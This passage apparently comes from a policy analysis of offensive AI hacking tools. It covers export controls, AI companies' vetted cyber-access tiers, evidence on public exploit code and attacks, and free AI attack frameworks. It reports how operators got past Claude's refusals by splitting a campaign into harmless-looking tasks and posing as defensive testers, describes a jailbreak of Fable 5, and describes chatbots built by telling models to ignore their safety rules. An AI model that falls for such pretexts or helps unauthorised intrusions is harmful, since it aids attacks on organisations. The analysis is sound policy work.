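Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders more than attackers. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Other people would probably have found the flaw anyway. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are harder to fix. In Shevlane and Dafoe's example, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no patch can remove people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will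 do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so this conclusion alone does not settle whether to publish.

AI attack agents fall between these examples. They break into computers, which can be patched. But as Lin and colleagues note, most real breaches involve stolen passwords, badly configured systems, deceptive emails and fixes that nobody installed. Each organisation has to correct these problems separately. An organisation can learn what to fix from a published agent only by running it, and the organisations least able to do so are often the easiest to attack.

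Researchers also commonly argue that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their objection is sound for a field whose members mostly follow shared norms. It is weaker for attack agents, because coding models now help people with little training build a harness, and many of those people have never heard of the norms. Holding back one ordinary agent therefore achieves less than it would have in 2020. Holding back an unusually capable one may still give defenders time, during which researchers can publish detection methods or share the code with a limited group.

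## Export licences and vetted access to offensive AI

Sharing an attack tool with a limited group means deciding who belongs in it. Governments decide this through export licences, and since early 2026 AI companies have done so by checking customers who want help with hacking. Both systems depend mainly on who receives a capability, and the supplier's motives matter much less than in criminal law. A vendor with good intentions can still break export law by selling to the wrong government.

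### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each member then controls through its own export laws. The United States, Russia, India and most EU countries belong to it, but China does not. In 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the lists.

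"Intrusion software" means software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections, and which also either extracts or alters data or makes a program follow outside instructions. Most payloads fit this definition, and so do many exploits. But Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that intrusion software itself needs no licence. The control covers products specially designed to generate, direct or deliver it, and the "technology", meaning technical information, for developing it. Cobalt Strike's server software is therefore controlled, but the implant it directs is not. One advantage of leaving implants out is that a person whose laptop has one on it doesn't need an export licence to take the laptop abroad.

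Researchers objected most to the control on technology. Suppose an American finds the CV-upload flaw in software made by a German company. A convincing report would include a proof of concept and an explanation of how it works, and both could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher might need a licence to tell the vendor about the flaw. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* adds that Symantec, FireEye and other companies thought the definition also covered ordinary security products, which often alter how a system runs. The US Commerce Department withdrew its 2015 proposal for applying the control after receiving many critical comments.

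The control did affect some of the companies its drafters had in mind. VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits to the US National Security Agency and other customers, announced that it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries, according to Just Security.

### The 2017 exemptions and the American rule

In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also excluded products that only deliver ordinary software updates. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, told CyberScoop that people doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad.

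These exemptions are fairly narrow, because both definitions involve communicating with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. The American can now send the German company an exploit without a licence, but the exemptions don't cover sending the same exploit privately to a tester in another country for use on his own clients, or selling an attack framework.

The United States did not adopt the control until October 2021, in a rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export licensing. Its rule came with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets vendors sell to most customers in most countries without applying for anything. The main limits are:

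- the exception does not cover countries under a US embargo, such as Iran and North Korea;
- it does not cover most sales to government customers in a longer list of countries, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia;
- for China, Russia and some others it also excludes most private customers, although disclosure and incident response remain free;
- a vendor cannot use it if they know, or have reason to know, that the customer will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

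The last limit again depends on the supplier's state of mind, with the same "reason to know" standard as the wiretap statute. If the programmer in the earlier example sold his framework to a man in Australia who wanted to get into his former employer's network, he would lose the exception and could be breaking export law. Export law would not apply if the buyer were an American citizen living in Ohio.

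The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, includes the Wassenaar entries in its list, so exporters need authorisation to send the listed tools outside the EU. It also has a rule for unlisted products designed to covertly monitor people. An exporter who knows from their own checks that a customer intends to use such a product for internal repression or serious human rights violations must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. This rule fits phone spyware much better than a penetration-testing framework.

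### Published code

Wassenaar, the EU and the United States all exempt code that anyone can freely copy. Wassenaar and the EU exclude software "in the public domain", which here means available without restrictions on passing it on, even if it is copyrighted. American regulations exclude "published" software, although authors must first notify the government by email if the code contains non-standard encryption. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) reported the worry that Metasploit would need an export licence. That worry made more sense for Rapid7's paid editions than for the free version.

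The exclusion has historical reasons. In the 1990s the United States required licences to publish encryption code, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued, arguing that this violated the First Amendment. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with him in 1999, and the government loosened its rules before the case ended. A licence for publication would also be hard to enforce, since the author can't know who will download the code.

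But this has the strange result that a vendor who checks every buyer of an attack tool has to consider export law for each foreign sale, while someone who posts the same program for anyone to download, including governments on the restricted list, does not. An AI attack framework that customers buy could well fall under the control, because it helps generate and direct intrusion software. ARTEX, which its developer gave away, would count as published.

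### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with the commercial market in hacking tools and services. The process has produced a declaration and, in April 2025, a voluntary code of practice for governments, which more than twenty countries have endorsed. The code covers how governments buy and use these products as well as how they regulate sellers, including through export controls. Its coverage of government use fills a gap, because export licences do little to control what a government does with spyware made at home.

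The Process treats authorised testing and good-faith research as legitimate parts of the market that governments should avoid hampering. It doesn't define them precisely enough to settle a disputed case, and because the code isn't binding, nobody is required to define them further. It also concerns companies that offer intrusion products commercially, so developers of free tools are again mostly outside its scope.

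### Why AI companies stopped relying on what users say

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. In an account published that November, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work.

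Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators got around this partly by splitting the campaign into small tasks that each looked harmless, and partly by telling Claude they worked for a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Real testers truthfully say the same thing every day, and a model that sees only the conversation can't reliably tell them from impostors. Accepting every such claim would help spies, while rejecting them all would make the model useless to testers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates.

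AI companies have responded by checking the customer's account as well as the request. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and in April added levels for people willing to prove more about themselves. By then Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it was unwilling to release generally. Anthropic gave the model, and later its successor Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations under the name Project Glasswing, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

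### Allowed, restricted and banned work

Both companies now sort security work into roughly three kinds. The first is reviewing code, patching known flaws and sorting through alerts, which anyone can do with the ordinary models. A second kind, which includes writing exploits and running penetration tests, is blocked by default, but verified customers can unlock it. Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's programme, describes a third kind with little or no defensive use, such as developing ransomware, which Anthropic blocks for everyone.

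Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists what remains off limits to approved customers: mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and anything the user says is malicious. Some of these bans apply even if the system's owner has agreed, although a client might reasonably pay to learn whether its servers would survive a denial-of-service attack. The ban in OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy depends more on permission. OpenAI says it covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised.

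The tiers as of early December 2026 are:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, exploits, writing offensive tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
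| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised security assessments and vulnerability research |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models answered requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits together. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained for security work and offered only through Red, answered 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses most such requests. The test measured how often the models answered, not whether the answers worked.

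Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out in November, and even Red customers need separate approval to use it. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers had used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. Google's Fairwind Program similarly gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the cyber guardrails.

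Anthropic's checks get stricter with each tier of access. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and the company aims to answer within two days. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can qualify with an accreditation such as CREST, a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw, or membership of a recognised response network. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference. All Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks and tight control over accounts and devices. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access.

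By default, Anthropic's approval covers only the customer's own systems. A firm that wants to test its clients' systems with these models must get each service approved separately, and its clients must never prompt the model themselves. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers give the unlocked model their own instructions, as most AI attack frameworks do. OpenAI also bars customers from passing Daybreak access on to others, though it runs a partner programme for security companies.

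Access has also widened quickly. In April, only Project Glasswing's members could use a Mythos model. By December, a verified individual on a paid plan could use the latest one, with the safeguards set for Defense Access. Project Glasswing was more a head start for defenders than a lasting restriction.

### What vetting can miss

These checks would have made the 2025 campaign harder, because claiming to work for a testing firm no longer unlocks much by itself. A determined state could still set up a real company. Members of the Conti ransomware group reportedly used fake American firms to buy Brute Ratel, and a spy agency can wait a year for a business registration to age. It could also recruit someone at an approved firm or steal an approved account. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, and Anthropic is phasing out long-lived passwords for programs,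 which thieves can copy and resell.

The larger gap is that suppliers rely on the user's word that a test is authorised. Anthropic asks an in-house or government red team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI requires users to test only systems that they own or have permission to test. A supplier could instead ask the owner to prove consent, for example by placing a file on the website that the model is about to attack. Companies that issue web security certificates already use a similar check. This would work for a public website, but it would be clumsy for a test that moves through hundreds of internal machines, and an intruder who already controlled the site could place the file.

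The companies therefore also watch what approved customers do. Anthropic requires most of them to let it keep their data so that it can review suspicious activity and withdraw access. Fortra can't do this with a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. Still, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### Small firms and independent researchers

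Critics often object that vetting favours large companies. Established firms have certificates, accreditations and staff to fill in forms, but people working alone have found many important flaws. The tiers partly support this objection. Anthropic's route for smaller firms looks manageable, so the sharper divide is between organisations of any size and individuals, who can't apply for Red Team Access at all. In August, OpenAI offered Red to approved individuals, but its current rules exclude new individual applicants, with a few exceptions.

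This matters for people who build offensive tools, because Anthropic lists writing them as Red Team work. An employee of a testing firm can get full help with an attack framework, and a hobbyist writing the same program for the same reason can't. HD Moore would not have qualified for full help in 2003, since he built Metasploit in his own time and his employer was nervous about it. Today this might not hamper him badly, because much of a framework is ordinary code that any model will help to write, though the exploits would be harder to develop.

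Access can also depend on an applicant's location and clients. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. A capable tester in an authoritarian country may therefore be refused for reasons unrelated to their conduct. A company can also narrow or withdraw access at its discretion. Applicants Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days but have no independent appeal.

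The companies can reply that most defensive work doesn't need the top tier, that individuals get the lower one within days, and that they are spending money on people who couldn't otherwise pay. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those protecting essential services, and Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. These measures are useful, but they don't help researchers who aren't eligible.

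The better reply is that a model able to produce hundreds of working Linux exploits is dangerous enough to justify some unfairness, particularly if access widens within months, as it did for Mythos. The strength of this argument depends on how far the restricted models are ahead of those anyone can download. If they are far ahead, the delay gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities, but otherwise vetting mostly inconveniences honest independent researchers while criminals use the downloadable models, as most of the attackers in the FBI's ARTEX warning did.

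### The June 2026 export order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which requires the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models. According to an analysis in Just Security, the order describes the framework as voluntary and creates no licensing requirement.

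Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. It relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it even if nothing leaves the country. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, according to Tech Policy Press, so it switched both models off for everyone.

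The government did not publish its reasons. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reported that officials acted after an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the method essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that the same standard would block the release of nearly all new models. The company had an interest in saying so, but Reddie also thinks that jailbreak-proof models are not possible for now.

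On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively find and address security risks, DW reported. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration finished its framework in August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name.

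It is doubtful that export law allows the government to restrict access to an AI model. According to Lawfare, the order to Anthropic was the first time the government had enforced export controls over such access. A Biden-era rule had briefly put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it. The government could argue instead that a model might give a foreign user controlled technical information, such as how to develop intrusion software. One objection, made in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is that the user has only potential access to answers that don't exist yet, which the Commerce Department has said doesn't count as releasing technology. No court has ruled on the question, because Anthropic complied and the order lasted less than three weeks.

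If governments keep treating capable models as weapons, the controls will fall mainly on models that companies host. Reddie notes that downloadable models have so far not faced export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are published. The order did not cover harnesses either, so someone running an attack framework on Fable 5 on 12 June would have lost access to the model that night but could have connected the framework to another model the next day.

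## Measurements of how public attack tools are used

Publication norms, vetting and export licences all depend on the idea that it matters who can get an attack tool. People who publish their tools often answer that criminals would manage without them and that defenders gain more from them. Researchers have tested parts of this disagreement with data, mostly by studying exploits for single flaws. These are the easiest to count because each flaw has a CVE number and a publication date, and security companies record attempts to exploit it. There is much less data on whole frameworks, and even less on what defenders gain.

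### Published exploit code and later attacks

Cyentia Institute, an American research firm, published an early estimate in *Prioritization to Prediction*, its 2018 study of more than 94,000 flaws. It found that attackers were seven times as likely to use a flaw if exploit code existed for it, and that the number of attacks detected rose fivefold when the code came out.

Some of the same researchers then built the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that somebody will attack a given flaw. For the first version, described in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues took the flaws published over two years from June 2016 and checked whether security companies had seen attackers use each one within twelve months of publication.

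| Flaws | Number | Share attacked within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With a published proof of concept | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| With an exploit in a toolkit such as Metasploit | 283 | 37.1% |

These raw shares also reflect other things that make a flaw attractive, such as how many people use the software. The researchers therefore ran a regression that controlled for the software's maker, the kind of flaw and the number of web pages cited in its CVE entry. The odds of an attack were still about 4.5 times higher with a proof of concept and 7.4 times higher with a toolkit exploit.

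*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which was built from data on 192,035 flaws and 6.4 million records of attack activity. Published exploit code contributed more to the predictions than any other group of factors. The paper also evaluates a rule of patching every flaw that has a Metasploit module. Of those flaws, 60.5% saw attack activity in the 30 days after 1 December 2022, compared with 53.2% of the flaws on CISA's official list of those that attackers are known to have used. But flaws with a Metasploit module made up only 14.9% of all the flaws attacked in that period.

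The current version of EPSS, from June 2026, scores more than 318,000 flaws and is 23% better than the fourth version at identifying those that attackers use, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. EPSS is good evidence that exploit code and attacks tend to occur together, but it cannot show that the code causes the attacks, because a signal can be useful for prediction without being a cause. Outsiders also can't easily use EPSS to investigate the cause. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that the organization that runs it does not share the underlying data, model or source code.

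### Whether the code causes the attacks

The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) examined whether public exploit code leads to more attacks. Kenna Security, a company that helped businesses decide which flaws to fix first, commissioned the report. The data covered nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and the patching records of nearly 500 organisations. According to its figures, attackers used about a fifth of the flaws that had public exploit code and under 3% of the rest. Among the flaws they used, those with public code drew almost 15 times as much attack activity, spread across six times as many organisations.

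Attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when the exploit code was released before the patch than when the patch came first. Cyentia Institute's earlier *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) made the same comparison for 473 exploited flaws and found a shift of 47 days. Cyentia warned against reading much into the difference between the two numbers, because the measured shift grows with the length of the observation period.

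Cyentia found that releasing exploit code before a patch did not lead defenders to patch or detect attacks sooner. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the code came first and 53 days when the patch came first. Detection rules also tended to appear sooner when the patch came first, perhaps because the vendor and the researcher had coordinated.

Cyentia went too far in saying it had ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days. Attackers sometimes use a flaw before its vendor knows about it, and a researcher who spots the attacks may publish code while the vendor is still writing a patch. Both the code and the attacks would then come early, even if the code had no effect on the attacks. None of the hypotheses Cyentia tested covers this case.

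Dangerous flaws also attract both exploit writers and attackers. According to *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), the types of flaw with the most public proofs of concept tend to be easy to exploit and high in impact, which is also what criminals want. Toolkit maintainers choose in a similar way, and Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) treats their lists as a guide to which flaws have seemed worth weaponizing. Cyentia partly allowed for this in 2021 by comparing only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, and the gap in attack activity grew to nearly 30 times, so the type of flaw can't be the whole explanation. But two flaws of the same type can still differ greatly if one is in a popular email server and the other in a program few people use.

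Capable attackers may also have substitutes for public exploit code. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws whose fixes were on GitHub. For 97.1% of them, the fix was public before the flaw was officially disclosed, typically by 18 days. A skilled reader can often work out the flaw from the fix, and *PoCEvolve* describes a system that uses a language model to do this automatically. If such systems work well, published exploits will matter less to anyone who can run one, though someone still has to build it.

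Most of the sensors behind the attack records detect only attacks for which somebody has written a detection rule, as Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge. Public code makes a rule easier to write, so attacks on flaws without public code are more likely to go undetected, which would exaggerate the 15-fold difference. The records also don't distinguish criminals from penetration testers. Jacobs and colleagues believe that testers account for little of the activity, but they had no reliable way to check. The uncertainty matters most for Metasploit, because testers use it so often.

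Some databases record the publication of an exploit as if it were an attack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that 40% of the exploitation records in its first dataset were entries for published exploit code. Correcting the error cut the number of flaws that attackers had apparently used before disclosure from 458 to 86. A study that missed this error would find a strong link between exploit code and attacks because it had counted the same event as both.

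On this evidence, publishing exploit code before a patch exists probably does harm. It plausibly gives attackers a head start, and Cyentia looked for an offsetting benefit and found none. The evidence against publishing after the patch is weaker, because it rests mostly on comparing flaws that have public exploit code with flaws that don't. Cyentia still recommended a longer gap between releasing a patch and publishing an exploit, since organisations take weeks or months to install fixes.

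### Which tools turn up in intrusions

These studies provide little evidence about tools like Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, which intruders mostly use once they are inside a network. Evidence on those tools comes from incident reports, code found in malware and internet scans.

Incident reports provide the most certain evidence of who was using a tool. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods last updated in May 2026, lists campaigns in which intruders acquired tools rather than writing their own. In one, an intruder used AI and publicly available tools to breach the Mexican government's systems. Such lists cover only breaches that somebody discovered, investigated and wrote up, so they show that criminals use public tools but not how often.

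In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, looked for unreported uses of public attack tools. He compiled dozens of open-source hacking libraries into the many forms their code can take, then searched a large collection of malware for matches (Intezer, *Advanced Pasta Threat*, 2020). The resulting map covered 129 tools, according to Information Security Buzz (2020), and he looked for users ranging from minor malware gangs to state-sponsored groups. The map is now a historical record, since it predates both the crackdown on Cobalt Strike and AI attack tools. His method is still better than relying on incident reports alone, because it can detect a small library inside a larger program.

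The map also showed that open code can help defenders. Criminals who borrow code save development time, but Litvak told The Daily Swig in *Malware cartographers offer their insights* that code from open-source tools is hard to disguise, so defenders can search for it. Intezer had found many almost undetected tools belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group, by searching for programs that contained one public library.

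Several companies count command and control servers by scanning the internet. According to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of the servers running offensive security tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Metasploit came second with more than 10%. Most of the top twenty tools were at least partly open source.

Cobalt Strike's fall came partly from a slight drop in its servers and partly from Recorded Future adding other tools to its tracking. The company calls its yearly comparisons imperfect because of those additions. According to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026), Sliver, a free open-source rival, overtook Cobalt Strike in the first half of 2026 after Sliver's count rose by 58%. In Recorded Future's ranking for 2025, Sliver had fallen from fifth place. The two companies cover different periods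 and count different things, so neither ranking reliably measures what criminals prefer. But Sliver's rise fits Fortra's expectation that some criminals would switch tools.

Internet scans usually can't identify who operates the servers they find. Recorded Future thinks that people have used most of the tools it tracks for both legitimate and malicious purposes. *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a short, sharp rise in December 2025 in Cobalt Strike servers on networks that a months-old organisation had recently acquired. Censys stressed that it was not accusing anyone of malicious intent. One operator, whether a criminal or a training company, can therefore change the worldwide count. Counts of ARTEX servers have the same weakness.

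### Evidence that defenders benefit

The best measurement of defensive benefit concerns a tool that was not public. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied the effects of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. He compared data from October 2025 to September 2026 for 13 large American members and 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms already excluded.

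Members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of these seem to have been new discoveries rather than a backlog, and the vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The average number of flaws found by a member's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. Compared with a group of large non-Chinese firms, public exploit code for members' products increased by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. But the number of flaws that attackers used within three months did not change, perhaps because attackers can pursue only a limited number of flaws at once.

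That last result is less certain than it sounds. Attackers used only about 6.5 of the members' newly disclosed flaws a month, so the data could rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise. The Chinese firms also differ from the members in size and in the disclosure rules they follow, and Mosk couldn't see whether customers had installed the patches. Members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month and had not yet disclosed most of them, so fixing them may become a bottleneck later.

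Attackers had no access to the model, but both attackers and defenders could use an openly released agent. The study is therefore better evidence for giving defenders a head start than for publishing such tools. There doesn't appear to be a comparable count of flaws found and fixed with openly released AI attack tools. The test of Stanford's ARTEMIS shows what such a tool can do under its developers' supervision, but it doesn't cover what the public did with the code afterwards.

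Public exploits also help defenders write detection rules, but with a delay. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined 33 flaws that had both a public Python proof of concept and a detection rule, and found that the first rule typically appeared 22 days after the code. An attacker who copies the code on its first day therefore often has about three weeks before a published rule can catch them. The paper also presents a system that automatically turns proofs of concept into rules, which could shorten the delay.

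Abuse of public attack tools is much easier to count than their benefit. A break-in leaves a victim, logs and often a police report, while an attack that failed because someone had fixed the flaw leaves no such evidence. Penetration testers usually promise their clients confidentiality, so their findings rarely become public. Many findings have no CVE number because they concern weak passwords or badly configured systems rather than faulty software. Even when a flaw gets a number, its public record may credit the finder but seldom names the tool.

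People who never use a tool can also benefit from it. Mosk found that after the launch, outside researchers who had specialised in members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many as before in other firms' products. Part of the fall may continue an earlier trend, but if the shift is real, counting only what the model found would understate its value. Counting only what testers found with Mimikatz would likewise leave out the changes to Windows that followed its release.

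### What a better study would compare

Exploit code is hard to study because its publication follows interest in a flaw. A better study would use cases in which the timing changed for an unrelated reason, such as the extra 30-day delay that Project Zero introduced in 2021 for every flaw the vendor fixed in time. Researchers could check whether attacks on those flaws started later than before, compared with similar flaws from teams that hadn't changed their rules. The result might be imprecise, though, because attackers go on to use few of the flaws that Project Zero handles.

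An experiment would give clearer evidence. The maintainers of a toolkit such as Metasploit could delay some new modules by a randomly chosen number of weeks and publish the schedule afterwards. They already decide when each module is ready, so a few weeks' delay would inconvenience testers only slightly. The study should count organisations that suffered a break-in, not attempts recorded by sensors, and it should analyse separately the flaws that criminals were already using.

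For whole frameworks, researchers can usefully compare kinds of attacker. If public tools mainly save criminals effort, intrusions should increase after a release among groups that previously lacked such a tool, and change little among state groups that have their own. If groups with private tools cause most of the harm, the argument that criminals have substitutes is strong. Investigators would need to record which groups adopted the framework and what they had used before, but incident reports often omit these details.

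Measuring the benefits of these tools requires separate data, and security testing firms are the obvious source. Without naming clients, they could report how many serious weaknesses they found with each tool, how many they would probably have missed without it, and how many the client had fixed six months later. Researchers could then compare confirmed break-ins and completed fixes for a freely available framework and one sold only to vetted customers. Vetting would look worthwhile if the restricted tool led to far fewer break-ins and nearly as many fixes. The sample would have to include small firms, because they are the most likely to lose a tool when its maker stops giving it away.

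## AI attack tools released to the public, 2025 to 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the owners of two free AI attack frameworks, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, stopped giving them away because criminals and state hackers were using them. Both owners had offered their software for authorised testing, and there is no public sign that either owner helped a particular intruder, as the convicted sellers of remote access tools did. Other AI hacking tools from this period range from chatbots that their sellers advertised for crime to a testing program whose author kept its most capable version private.

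### WormGPT and KawaiiGPT

The name WormGPT dates from 2023, when a young Portuguese programmer began selling access to a chatbot by that name on HackForums, where the makers of NanoCore and LuminosityLink had found customers. He advertised it as an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff", with subscriptions starting at about €60 a month. He later told Krebs on Security that he had begun blocking some subjects, including ransomware, and wanted people to see the service as uncensored, not criminal. He closed it in August 2023 and blamed the publicity.

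Other sellers took over the name WormGPT. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two products sold under that name on a criminal forum and concluded that they were existing models, Grok and Mixtral, with instructions to ignore their safety rules. That November, Palo Alto Networks described another version, WormGPT 4, which cost $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. When the researchers asked, WormGPT 4 produced a ransom note and a script for encrypting files.

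The same researchers covered KawaiiGPT, which appeared in July 2025. It was free on GitHub and took a few minutes to install. It answers in the style of a cute cartoon character, and its slogan combines the words "sadistic" and "pentesting".

Both chatbots produce text and code, but the customer still has to run the code against a target, so neither is an attack framework. Someone with some skill could get similar output from a downloadable model, so the chatbots probably add little harm.

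WormGPT is still the easiest tool in this section to classify under a purpose test. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required outward signs of a criminal purpose, such as advertising, and WormGPT's 2023 advertisement would surely qualify. A German prosecutor would have to focus on the malware, though, because many customers wanted help with fraudulent emails, and fraud is not one of the offences section 202c covers. An American prosecutor would have excellent evidence of intent but would still need to connect the seller to a crime that a customer committed or agreed to commit.

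KawaiiGPT is harder to classify because its makers gave it away and the branding may be a joke. Its slogan includes the word "pentesting", but that is weak evidence of the tool's purpose because anyone can apply the word to any tool.

### HexStrike AI and Villager

Muhammad Osama, a security researcher, published HexStrike AI in 2025 as free software under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Metasploit's. The tool connects a model such as Claude or GPT to more than 150 existing security programs. The documentation lists authorised tests, bug bounties and hacking competitions as proper uses and forbids testing without permission.

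On 26 August 2025, Citrix disclosed serious flaws in NetScaler, equipment that companies use to manage connections to their networks. Within days, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were claiming to have exploited the flaws with HexStrike AI. Forum members often boast, so this is weaker evidence than a victim's logs. By November 2026, however, CISA had named HexStrike among the frameworks it had seen attackers use.

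Osama told The Register that he had built the tool for defenders and that it contained no ready-made exploits for unknown flaws. He also said he was holding back a version that could draw on information about new vulnerabilities, because criminals might abuse it. This was a modest safeguard, since the existing version stayed online, but it suggests that he was weighing the risk. In Britain, where a supplier's belief matters, such a decision could count in a maker's favour as a sign of restraint, but also against him as evidence that he expects criminals among his users.

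In September 2025 Straiker, an AI security company, reported on Villager, a Chinese framework that anyone could install from the Python Package Index, the main public collection of Python add-ons. Straiker counted more than 10,000 downloads in about two months. Villager came from a group called Cyberspike, which presented its products as red-team tools. It ran hacking programs in temporary containers that erased themselves and their logs after 24 hours.

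Temporary containers are common in software development, but automatically deleting the logs fits poorly with authorised testing because testers need records for the client's report. According to Straiker, an earlier Cyberspike product included AsyncRAT, a free remote access tool, with functions for logging keystrokes, switching on webcams and taking over accounts on the chat service Discord. This is harder to explain, since companies rarely hire testers to take over their employees' Discord accounts. A prosecutor in a country with a purpose test could use both the log deletion and the earlier product against the group, even though Straiker's report focused more on the risk that criminals would adopt Villager, as they had Cobalt Strike, than on known victims.

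### CyberStrikeAI

On paper, CyberStrikeAI looks like the most respectable of the free frameworks. Its developers describe a platform that combines planning and execution with human oversight, evidence and replay in an "auditable workspace". Those functions are useful to a testing firm, which has to show a client what it did, but of little use to a criminal. Its GitHub front page carried a warning to use it only on systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test.

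In March 2026 the security company Team Cymru linked the AI attack tool CyberStrikeAI to a campaign against Fortinet firewalls in dozens of countries. Kaspersky later described attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which intruders used the tool after breaking in, and went from scouting the network to controlling all of it.

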